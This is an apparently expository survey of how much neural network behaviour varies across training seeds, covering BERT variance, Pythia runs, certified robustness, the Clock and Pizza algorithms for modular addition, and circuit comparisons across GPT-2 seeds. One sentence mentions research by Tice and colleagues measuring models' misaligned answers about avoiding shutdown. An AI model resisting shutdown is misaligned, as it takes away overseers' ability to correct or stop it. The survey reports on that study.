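Jordan says the reason is unknown, but his results agree with a theory other researchers worked out for a very simple classifier. Training changes only the weights that affect the classifier's answers on the training examples. If a new kind of input has features that never appeared in training, the classifier's answer depends partly on weights that still have their random starting values. Neural networks are more complicated, but something similar may happen in them.

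A rough calculation rules out luck with the test questions as the explanation for the variation between the BERT models. Even if a HANS subcase had only 100 sentences, independent mistakes would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, whereas the standard deviation for swapped pairs was 17 points.

That is also about 66 times the spread on sketches, so a change in the data does not necessarily make runs differ widely. The sketch test covers many kinds of object, and a run that does better on some may do worse on others, leaving its overall score about the same. Every swapped pair in HANS requires the same decision, so a model that relies on the shortcut gets nearly all of them wrong.

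A baseline measured on one shifted test set can't replace a baseline measured on another. Among Jordan's 1,000 classifiers, accuracy on sketches was essentially unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet. The only sizeable correlation was between accuracy on sketches and accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, though one score explained only 14% of the variance in the other.

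### Language models trained from scratch

All the BERT runs above shared their pretraining. Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 pretraining runs in which language models with 14 million to 410 million weights were trained from scratch. The runs were alike in most respects. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds. Whatever the seed, most measures began to improve at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and were close to their final level by about step 10,000.

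The models' individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two models will sometimes give the same answer by chance. If $p_o$ is the proportion of questions on which they agree and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the researchers compared each model with the first seed of the same size, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training. They suspect that all the models were then choosing the same wrong answer by default. Kappa later fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Average accuracy can therefore be steady while the answer to a particular question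 changes with the seed.

By comparison, 93.1% agreement between the fine-tuned BERT models would give a kappa of about 0.9 if the three labels were equally common. Agreement was more likely between those models because they shared a pretrained checkpoint and were far more accurate on their task.

On four tests where all the models beat chance, only two runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both were at the largest size, and both had spikes in their training error. If one run in five fails like this, a researcher who trains three models has about an even chance of seeing no failures. The two runs' weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell, but predicting the final scores reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

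The researchers also tracked gender bias, which varied widely between seeds. They think this variation comes mostly from small or poorly designed tests rather than real differences in bias. An unreliable test will make almost any property appear to depend on the seed.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, repeated pretraining at a much larger scale. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They varied only the initial weights and kept the data order the same. The table gives the standard deviation between runs on some of their tests, averaged over training. The last column, calculated from the paper's confidence intervals, gives the largest standard deviation that unrelated mistakes could produce on a test of that length.

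| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Most that unrelated mistakes could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU (exam questions, answered by letter) | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU-Cloze (same questions, scored on the answer text) | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
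| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model. But they compare a standard deviation with an interval that extends about two standard errors either way, which makes the variation between seeds look smaller than it is. When both are expressed as standard deviations, the variation between seeds is roughly 1.6 times what unrelated mistakes could produce on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, so the runs must really differ on those tests.

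The MMLU result is odd because the models were hardly better than chance, averaging 25.9% on questions with four options. Perhaps a model that cannot identify the right answer favours a particular letter, and that letter differs between runs. When the same models were scored on the text of each answer rather than its letter, they averaged 37.5% and varied less than half as much. The question format can therefore change the seed baseline considerably, even for the same models and subject.

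Madaan and colleagues also recommend continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to an answer, rather than counts of right and wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, dividing the mean by the standard deviation between runs gives 46 for accuracy and 382 for probability. This ratio is misleading because a model that knows nothing would still give each of four options a probability of about 0.25. Using only the improvement over chance reduces probability's advantage on ARC-Challenge from about eightfold to less than twofold, and makes accuracy the better measure on HellaSwag. To choose a measure for a retraining contrast, a researcher should divide the expected effect size by the standard deviation between runs.

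These ten runs suggest that scores on long, ordinary tests are fairly steady between runs for models with 7 billion weights, usually to within a point. They provide no evidence about other properties, such as reliance on a shortcut. Van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints were not public, so outside researchers could not use them to study those properties.

### Certified robustness

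A classifier is robust around an input if no sufficiently small change to that input alters its answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this property varies across seeds. They trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits. For each network, they used a program to try to prove robustness around 100 images, allowing every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount. A network's certified robustness is the percentage of images for which the proof succeeded.

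When each pixel could change by up to 0.007, the networks' robustness scores averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Their accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once its accuracy reached 99.4%. The stopping rule doesn't explain the spread in robustness, and neither does chance variation across the images. If results on the 100 images were unrelated to one another, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The networks' scores on the first 50 images also had a correlation of 0.99 with their scores on the other 50.

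The spread depends heavily on how much change the researcher allows. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the limit rose from 0.006 to 0.008. In that range, a network that tolerates slightly more change than another will pass on many more images. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the networks' tolerances differed by about 0.001, or around 15%. The variation looks moderate when reported as a distance, but very large when reported as a percentage of images at a fixed limit. The choice of measure could have the same effect for any property defined by a cutoff.

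Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of Mars. The standard deviation was about 5 or 6 points at most limits and 11.8 at the largest. The correlation between the two halves of the test was as low as 0.31, which Le and Cao take as a warning that a network that scores well may not keep its advantage on new images. But with ten networks and 50 images in each half, the low correlation could mean that the test was too short to rank the networks.

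Le and Cao also examined 11 papers that propose ways to improve certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the 28.9-point variation between runs for handwritten digits. This is a good reason to ask for repeated runs, but it doesn't show that the improvements are noise, because Le and Cao used ordinary training and networks trained for robustness may vary more or less.

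### Which properties have been steady

Accuracy on new examples from the training source has usually varied little between runs, as long as the test has many examples and training doesn't fail. Exceptions such as BERT-large and the two outliers among the 410-million-weight models come from training procedures that sometimes fail. The timing of the main phases of language-model training and behaviour that the training data strongly encourages have also varied little. For example, every BERT model made the same mistakes on passives.

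Individual answers vary much more between runs than average accuracy does. The largest differences have appeared in properties that training does not determine, such as how a model handles sentences for which a shortcut and the real grammar give different answers, or how far an image can change before its label from the classifier changes. A researcher can often guess whether a property will vary widely by asking whether a model that behaved differently would have had a higher training error. If it would not, large differences between runs are likely.

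The misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues measured could vary between runs, because learning to predict web text may only weakly constrain how a model answers a question about avoiding shutdown. Most of the evidence that training is stable concerns ordinary test scores.

A baseline from someone else's runs can help with planning, but it may be far off even for the same task. On MRPC, changing from BERT-base to BERT-large increased the estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution tenfold.

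## Telling whether two runs learned the same algorithm

Two networks can give the same answer to every question and still compute it differently. Behavioural tests cannot detect the difference, so a claim about how a network works needs measurements of its internals and a definition of "the same algorithm".

Addition modulo 59 is a useful test case because it has only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can check every one. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of the two numbers by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 80% of the pairs and kept only the runs that answered all the other pairs correctly. These runs used at least two algorithms, which the researchers named Clock and Pizza.

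### How Clock and Pizza work

Most of the networks were transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer begins by turning each input into a list of numbers, its embedding, which training adjusts. In some of the trained networks, the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 58 lay on circles. On one such circle, the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

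The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. With $k = 1$, the circle is like a clock face with 59 hours. Adding two numbers modulo 59 then means adding their angles. The network gives every possible answer $c$ a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the Clock algorithm in an earlier study. A Clock network multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings and combines the products:

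$$\cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb = \cos w(a+b)$$
$$\sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb = \sin w(a+b)$$

This gives the point on the circle that belongs to $a+b$. The network compares it with the point for each candidate answer by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The logit is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. The Clock algorithm requires the network to multiply one input by another. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes to the next step, because those contributions depend on the inputs.

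A Pizza network averages the two embeddings instead, which gives the point halfway between them:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the answers divide the circle into slices. The midpoint's angle is only half of what the network needs, and it may point the opposite way because the factor in front can be negative. Absolute values solve both problems, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ (the error never exceeds about 0.17). Subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates therefore gives roughly $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos w(a+b)$. Turning the axes by 45 degrees and repeating the calculation gives the matching sine. Comparing the result with each candidate answer, as in Clock, produces

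$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

No step multiplies one input by the other. ReLU units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so the absolute values are easy to build from them, using $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Real networks do this less tidily. For example, in a simple network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 units worked together on a single circle.

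The extra factor makes Pizza weak when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. With $k = 1$, the numbers 10 and 39 are 177 degrees apart, so their midpoint is almost at the centre, where all the slices meet. The table uses the formulas above to compare this pair with an easy one.

| Sum | Clock: logit of correct answer | Clock: lead over nearest wrong answer | Pizza: logit of correct answer | Pizza: lead over nearest wrong answer |
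|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 12 = 22 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.994 | 0.0056 |
| 10 + 39 = 49 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.027 | 0.00015 |

A Pizza network can still get 10 + 39 right by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Model A, the researchers' example of a Pizza network, relied mainly on circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For 10 and 39, the extra factors on these circles are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39. If the three circles count equally, the correct answer scores 0.91, well above the best wrong answer's 0.70.

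Zhong and colleagues confirmed this weakness by removing circles from trained networks. With only one circle left, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong for certain values of $a-b$. When they kept the six directions in which the embeddings varied most, which is enough for three circles, Model A scored 91.4% and Model B, their example of a Clock network, scored 100%.

### Scoring a network automatically

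Nobody can take apart hundreds of networks by hand, so Zhong and colleagues devised two scores that sort them.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether the two inputs affect the logits in the same way. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding would raise the logit fastest. The score is the average cosine similarity between the gradients for the two inputs, taken over a set $S$ of inputs and candidate answers:

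$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \text{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

In an ideal Pizza network, the output depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients with respect to each are identical and their similarity is 1. For an ideal Clock, differentiating the formula gives a similarity of $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%, so Model B is much closer to an ideal Clock than Model A is, but doesn't match it exactly.

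Distance irrelevance measures whether the network's confidence depends on how far apart the inputs are. Let $L_{a,b}$ be the logit of the correct answer. The score compares how much $L$ varies among pairs with the same difference $d$ to how much it varies overall:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{59}\sum_{d}\text{std}(L_{a,b} : a-b=d)}{\text{std}(L_{a,b} : \text{all } a, b)}$$

In an ideal Pizza network, pairs with the same difference all have the same correct logit, so $q$ is 0. An ideal Clock gives every pair a correct logit of 1, which leaves nothing to compare. In a real Clock network the logits do vary a little, but the variation has little to do with the distance, so $q$ is high. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels and describes Model A as the Clock, but all the measurements show that it is the Pizza.)

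The boundary between the two algorithms is less definite than these examples suggest. Zhong and colleagues describe distance irrelevance from 0 to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clock, but they used a cutoff of 0.6 when they mapped which settings favour which algorithm. A network that scores 0.5 would therefore be Clock by the first standard and Pizza by the second. They also think some networks are hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

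Comparing a network with only one candidate algorithm can also mislead. On each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Model A is not a Clock, but someone who tested only the Clock formula could easily have taken the 75% as evidence that it was.

### What varied between the runs

Zhong and colleagues conclude that small changes in settings and initial weights can lead networks to learn different algorithms. Their main experiments support the claim about settings but do not measure how often changing only the seed has this effect.

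To compare networks with and without attention, they introduced an attention rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 1, the network has ordinary attention. At 0, it always weights all inputs equally, which removes the easy way to multiply. They drew each run's attention rate at random. In one set of runs they also varied the network's width from 32 to 512, and in another they varied the number of layers from two to four. Nearly every run therefore had its own training procedure as well as its own initial weights.

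Clock was more common at high attention rates and Pizza at low ones, and in wider networks Clock became the more common algorithm only at a higher attention rate. Even with one run per setting, this pattern can be good evidence that the attention rate affects which algorithm a network learns, because random differences between many independent runs are unlikely to line up with the attention rate. But one run per setting does not show how often different seeds would produce Clock at that setting, so it cannot serve as a seed baseline.

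The main plots also leave out most of the networks, because they show only those with circular embeddings. Only 34.31% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers. The rest had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of them for future study. They noticed some of these networks at low attention rates. If the attention rate affects whether a network has circular embeddings, selecting the circular ones could distort the comparison between Clock and Pizza. At the least, a claim based on these plots applies only to networks with circular embeddings.

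McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the odd shapes in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They found that the two directions in such a plot come from circles with different frequencies, so the plot combines parts of two circles. This may not explain why so many networks failed the test for circular embeddings, because the test examined each direction separately, and a network would pass if every direction was a pure wave, even if the frequencies differed.

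### Repeated runs at one setting

Zhong and colleagues repeated some runs with fixed settings in two smaller experiments. In one, they trained each of several simple networks without attention many times. Networks that placed the two embeddings side by side had much higher distance irrelevance than networks that added them. This is a proper comparison of two distributions over runs, but they published the results only as plots.

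In the other experiment, they trained very wide networks with full attention and found a clear Pizza "after several tries", with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Networks with full attention can therefore learn Pizza. But they did not report how many tries it took or what the other runs learned, so we don't know how often networks learn Pizza at this setting.

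The largest set of repeated runs comes from *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025). They trained networks of four fixed designs: one with constant attention, one with full attention, and two without attention, one of which added the embeddings while the other concatenated them. They calculated both of Zhong and colleagues' scores for these networks. The main text gives a total of 703 networks and the appendix gives 703 per design, but either would be enough for a useful baseline.

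The full-attention networks' scores varied widely, and many overlapped with those of the constant-attention networks. Neither score always distinguished the two designs. A single full-attention network with a Clock-like score is therefore weak evidence of what full attention usually produces.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two attention designs, constant and full attention, are very close to each other on every measure, but their results are less clear. Individual runs of the two designs overlap, but the distributions are shifted. The researchers compared the distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For average distance irrelevance, the discrepancy was 0.21 between constant and full attention and 1.25 between the two designs without attention. For average gradient symmetricity, the values were 0.77 and 1.38, and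 the researchers rate the 0.77 as an "extremely strong difference".

That shift still can't be credited to attention alone, because the full-attention networks were trained with three times the learning rate of the constant-attention networks and 25 times the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Both designs also used a different batch size and learning rate from Zhong and colleagues' original study, so the seed baseline for the networks in that study could be wider or narrower.

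### One algorithm beneath both

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that sorting networks into Clocks and Pizzas is a mistake. They looked at the input to each unit in the first layer after attention. In most cases it was close to a sum of two waves, one for each number:

$$\cos(wa + \phi_a) + \cos(wb + \phi_b)$$

Here $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are shifts that the unit learns. If they are equal, with a common value $\phi$, the expression becomes

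$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

which depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, as in Pizza. When the researchers plotted the inputs to all the units that shared a frequency, equal shifts produced a filled disc, whereas unrelated shifts produced a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

They then downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza, and examined one frequency in each. Both gave nearly the same disc. In their own networks, the two shifts were usually close to equal with either type of attention. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

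That conclusion is probably too strong. The mathematical argument applies only if every unit receives a sum of two separate waves. This assumption rules out Clock from the start, so the conclusion depends on how well real units fit it. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some units in the full-attention networks also contain a wave in $a+b$, the quantity a Clock computes. They describe attention as a weak way of multiplying. Full-attention networks seem to mostly add embeddings and sometimes multiply them a little, which would also fit Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33%.

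McCracken and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, had already proposed that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, so the theorem does not apply exactly, but circles with different frequencies can be used similarly. Each circle gives high scores to the correct answer and to the numbers near it on that circle. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so adding the scores gives the correct answer the highest total. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

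Using several frequencies widens the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer. On any single circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.994 when the correct answer scores 1. With Model A's frequencies of 3, 17 and 44 and the Clock formula, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies needed for a good lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the frequency counts in their trained networks followed that pattern.

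To test the account, they trained networks with one to four layers over a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds at each setting. Each seed changed the initial weights and the split between training and test pairs. They replaced the units in the trained networks with fitted waves and checked whether accuracy stayed at 100%. They counted a setting as a failure if any of its ten runs failed. Most settings passed, although transformers with more than one layer also needed waves in $a+b$ after the first layer. This supports the wave description for most of the training procedures they tried, and with ten seeds per setting, the result is unlikely to reflect one lucky run.

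### Choosing the level of description

Zhong and colleagues and McCracken and colleagues can both be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. McCracken and colleagues use the analogy of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of connected points. Two programs can store the points differently and still both be breadth-first search. The number of different algorithms in a set of runs therefore depends on which differences between networks count.

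| Level of description | Two runs match if | Result for addition modulo 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | They answer every pair identically | All fully accurate runs match |
| Abstract algorithm | They combine a few frequencies to single out the answer | Most designs match, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Combining the inputs | They both multiply embeddings or both add them | Runs differ, often by degree |
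| Frequencies | Their circles have the same values of $k$ | Runs can differ, even with the same algorithm |
| Individual units | Each unit does the same job in both | No match to expect, since units have no fixed order |

A retraining contrast makes sense only if algorithms are compared at a level of detail where the two conditions could differ. The claim that attention causes networks to learn Clock is about how they combine their inputs. If every network that combines a few frequencies counts as having the same algorithm, networks trained with and without attention won't differ. If the frequencies must also match, two runs of the same procedure may count as different, and a contrast with one run per condition will very likely show an apparent effect that could come from the seed alone.

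The researcher should therefore choose the level, the score and the cutoff before looking at the results. Otherwise the same networks could support either the conclusion that neural networks vary widely or the conclusion that they all find the same solution.

A good level of description should also predict something. Clock and Pizza predict different levels of confidence on pairs such as 10 and 39, so the distinction is useful for studying which answers are fragile. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts how many frequencies a network needs, but predicts little about those pairs. An abstract description can also become so loose that every successful network matches it. McCracken and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, since their account has a known exception in one-layer networks without learned embeddings. These use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or 29 for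 addition modulo 59, instead of a handful.

Researchers have disagreed in the same way about other tasks. Addition modulo 59 is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements into a third that can always be undone. Applying one rearrangement of a list after another is also a group operation. According to McCracken and colleagues, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended Clock to group operations in general, proposing that networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and found that the networks instead sorted the rearrangements into cosets, equal-sized blocks defined by the structure of the group.

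More seeds alone would not settle a dispute between two teams over which algorithm their networks learned, because both teams could be describing the same networks in different terms. They would need to examine the same trained networks and find a measurement for which the two descriptions predict different results. McCracken and colleagues suggest that the coset-based account and their own are the same at a more abstract level, but this is still a conjecture for most mathematical groups.

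### When data order decides the algorithm

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied a task where, unlike in modular addition, the choice of algorithm affects the answers. Language models were given a series of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and had to predict the order of the objects after each step. Most of the experiments fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained model with 160 million weights, on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

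The models learned one of two algorithms. In the associative algorithm, each layer combines neighbouring blocks of rearrangements, doubling their length. A block covers two rearrangements after one layer and four after two, so seven layers are enough for 100. The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the combined rearrangement is even or odd, meaning whether it is equivalent to an even or an odd number of swaps between two objects. It does this by counting the odd rearrangements in the sequence, and the result rules out half of the possible final orders. It then works out the rest in a similar way to the associative algorithm.

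Li and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. In the first, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from each layer whether the total was even or odd. The probe succeeded at early layers in models with the shortcut. In the other models, it failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last. In the second test, they ran each model on a sequence with the first rearrangement changed, pasted in internal values from the original sequence, and measured how far this restored the original answer. Both tests always identified the same algorithm in a given model. Li and colleagues caution that a model could pass both tests and still work somewhat differently from the idealized algorithm.

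Both types of model did well on sequences about as long as those in training, but models with the plain associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer ones. Models with the shortcut could often still tell whether the total was even or odd after they began getting the exact order wrong. Describing the models at this level is useful here because the difference in mechanism predicts a difference in behaviour outside the training data.

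Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes with up to 12 data orders. Some fine-tuning runs that differed only in the order of the training data learned different algorithms. The seed's influence depended on the model family. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the shortcut, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the shortcut if they were not. Model size made little difference.

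Li and colleagues describe architecture and initialization as the biggest factors. "Initialization" includes the choice between pretrained and random starting weights, which is part of the training procedure and doesn't vary with the seed. The procedure therefore sets the odds that a run will learn each algorithm, and the data order can decide which one a particular run learns. These odds are known only roughly. If 6 of 12 runs at one setting learn the shortcut, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

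To sort this many models, Li and colleagues measured accuracy at different sequence lengths after 10,000 training steps, which takes less work than probing each one. The method can separate them because models with the shortcut learn early to tell even from odd over the whole sequence, well before they can predict the exact order. This is a practical way to build a seed baseline for a mechanism, provided that the accuracy results agree with the full tests on some of the runs.

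Li and colleagues also showed that an extra stage of training can change how likely a model is to learn each algorithm. Models with random starting weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict artificial text with a topic structure, written in the symbols of the three-object task. Models first trained to predict only whether the total was even or odd learned the shortcut, including pretrained Pythia models that would usually have learned the associative algorithm. As a control, Li and colleagues first trained models on random sequences of the same symbols. This did not change the proportions, so extra training on the symbols alone was not enough to produce the effect.

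## Comparing circuits and features across language models

Researchers could check how well the Clock and Pizza formulas fitted a network trained on modular addition, but they have no such formulas for most of what language models do. They can still find each model's circuit for a behaviour (the subset of components that carries out the computation) and compare the circuits by size, location and the effect of altering them.

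### Matching components by function

The components are usually attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads working in parallel, and each one brings information from earlier words to the current word. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, would not change the model's output. So it doesn't matter if head 2 in layer 3 does different jobs in different runs.

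Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that two components count as the same only if they meet the same functional definition, wherever they are. A researcher can then ask whether the matched components also appear at the same time in training, are in the same layer, or have the same connections to other components.

Trott compared attention heads that perform a very simple function, attending to the word or word piece immediately before the current one, across Pythia language models of four sizes. Each size had nine seeds, from the set that van der Wal and colleagues released. These heads tended to appear around training step 1,000 at every size, but the layer of the strongest head was less consistent. The layer results also changed when Trott scored attention in another way, while the timing results did not.

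In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention head that directs the most attention from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb" (food) or to "friendly" in "friendly lamb" (an animal). Across nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, that head was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. If a researcher changed the training data, retrained once and saw the head move from layer 3 to layer 4, the move would be no evidence that the data had an effect, because changing only the seed moves the head about half the time.

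Rivière and Trott describe these runs as differing only in their initial weights, but each Pythia seed also changed the training sequences, so the order of the data could be responsible too.

The comparison across seeds covers only where the heads attend. In the main model, Rivière and Trott also disabled the attention of the two most relevant heads. This reduced the match between the model's representations and human judgments of meaning more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. Averaged over training, the extra drop was about a fifth of the intact model's score. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this test in the other seeds, so the matched heads may not matter equally in every run.

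The match also depends on how strictly the researcher defines the function. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the main model's strongest head mostly attended to "of". The head may simply attend to the preceding word, which was the informative one in the original sentences.

The training procedure affects how much attention heads vary across seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares retrained copies of GPT-like models and reports that heads in the middle layers differed most. Training with weight decay made heads considerably more stable across seeds. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, varied much less than the heads. A researcher who expects an effect on the residual stream should therefore measure seed variation there.

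### Intervening on the components

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compare circuits by testing which components are enough to change the answer. Their test, called an interchange intervention, uses two inputs with different correct answers, a base and a donor. The researchers run the network on the base input but replace the values of a chosen set of components, $S$, with the values from the donor input. The intervention succeeds if the network then gives the donor's answer. If $\mu_S$ is the success rate for the set $S$, the circuit size at a threshold $\tau$ is the size of the smallest set that exceeds it:

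$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

He and colleagues first trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to output whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Each had only six hidden units, so the researchers could test every possible set of units. With a threshold of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. About half of all pairs of these networks differ in circuit size.

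He and colleagues tested language models on indirect-object identification, a standard task for studying circuits. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The donor prompt repeats Mary's name instead, so its answer is "John". They swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last word and checked which name the model preferred.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained using one recipe but different random seeds. All six models have 144 attention heads and were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. In the table, "8.4" means head 4 in layer 8, counting from zero.

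| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% | Smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |
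| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

At a threshold of 90%, all five seeds need the same number of heads, but two of them barely pass. A threshold of 91% would split the models three to two, as 95% does, and at 98% all five would need three heads. Whether the seeds seem to agree therefore depends on the threshold. The success rate of the best pair doesn't depend on it and has a standard deviation of 3.3 points across seeds, so it is a better measure for a retraining contrast than the number of heads.

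The circuit size can even change within one run. He and colleagues examined seed 21 at five checkpoints over the second half of its training. At the 95% threshold, the circuit needed two heads at the first checkpoint, three at the next three, and two at the last, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The best pair's success rate ranged only from 93.7% to 96.3%, but that range includes the threshold.

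The locations are partly consistent. Every seed has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. Two seeds share head 8.7, but five models with twelve heads in that layer have a 62% chance of at least one such match if head numbers are arbitrary.

OpenAI's model differs from the Stanford models in more than its random seed. It calculates attention slightly differently, and the Stanford researchers trained on OpenWebText, a public recreation of OpenAI's data. The best pair in OpenAI's model succeeds 46.6% of the time, about 14 standard deviations below the average for the five Stanford seeds. Seed variation in the Stanford recipe is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, but nobody can tell from these models which difference between the two procedures caused it.

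The test by He and colleagues shows which heads are enough to change the answer, but not what each head does. Two models that both need two heads could use them in different ways. To find out whether they do, a researcher would have to examine what each head attends to and how it affects the rest of the circuit.

### Circuits across checkpoints and model sizes

Before these comparisons between seeds, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined whether circuits persist during training and across model sizes. Biderman and colleagues summarize the results as showing that the high-level mechanisms were consistent. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size used much the same circuit for indirect-object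 identification, though larger models needed more components. The GPT-2 models used a different circuit.

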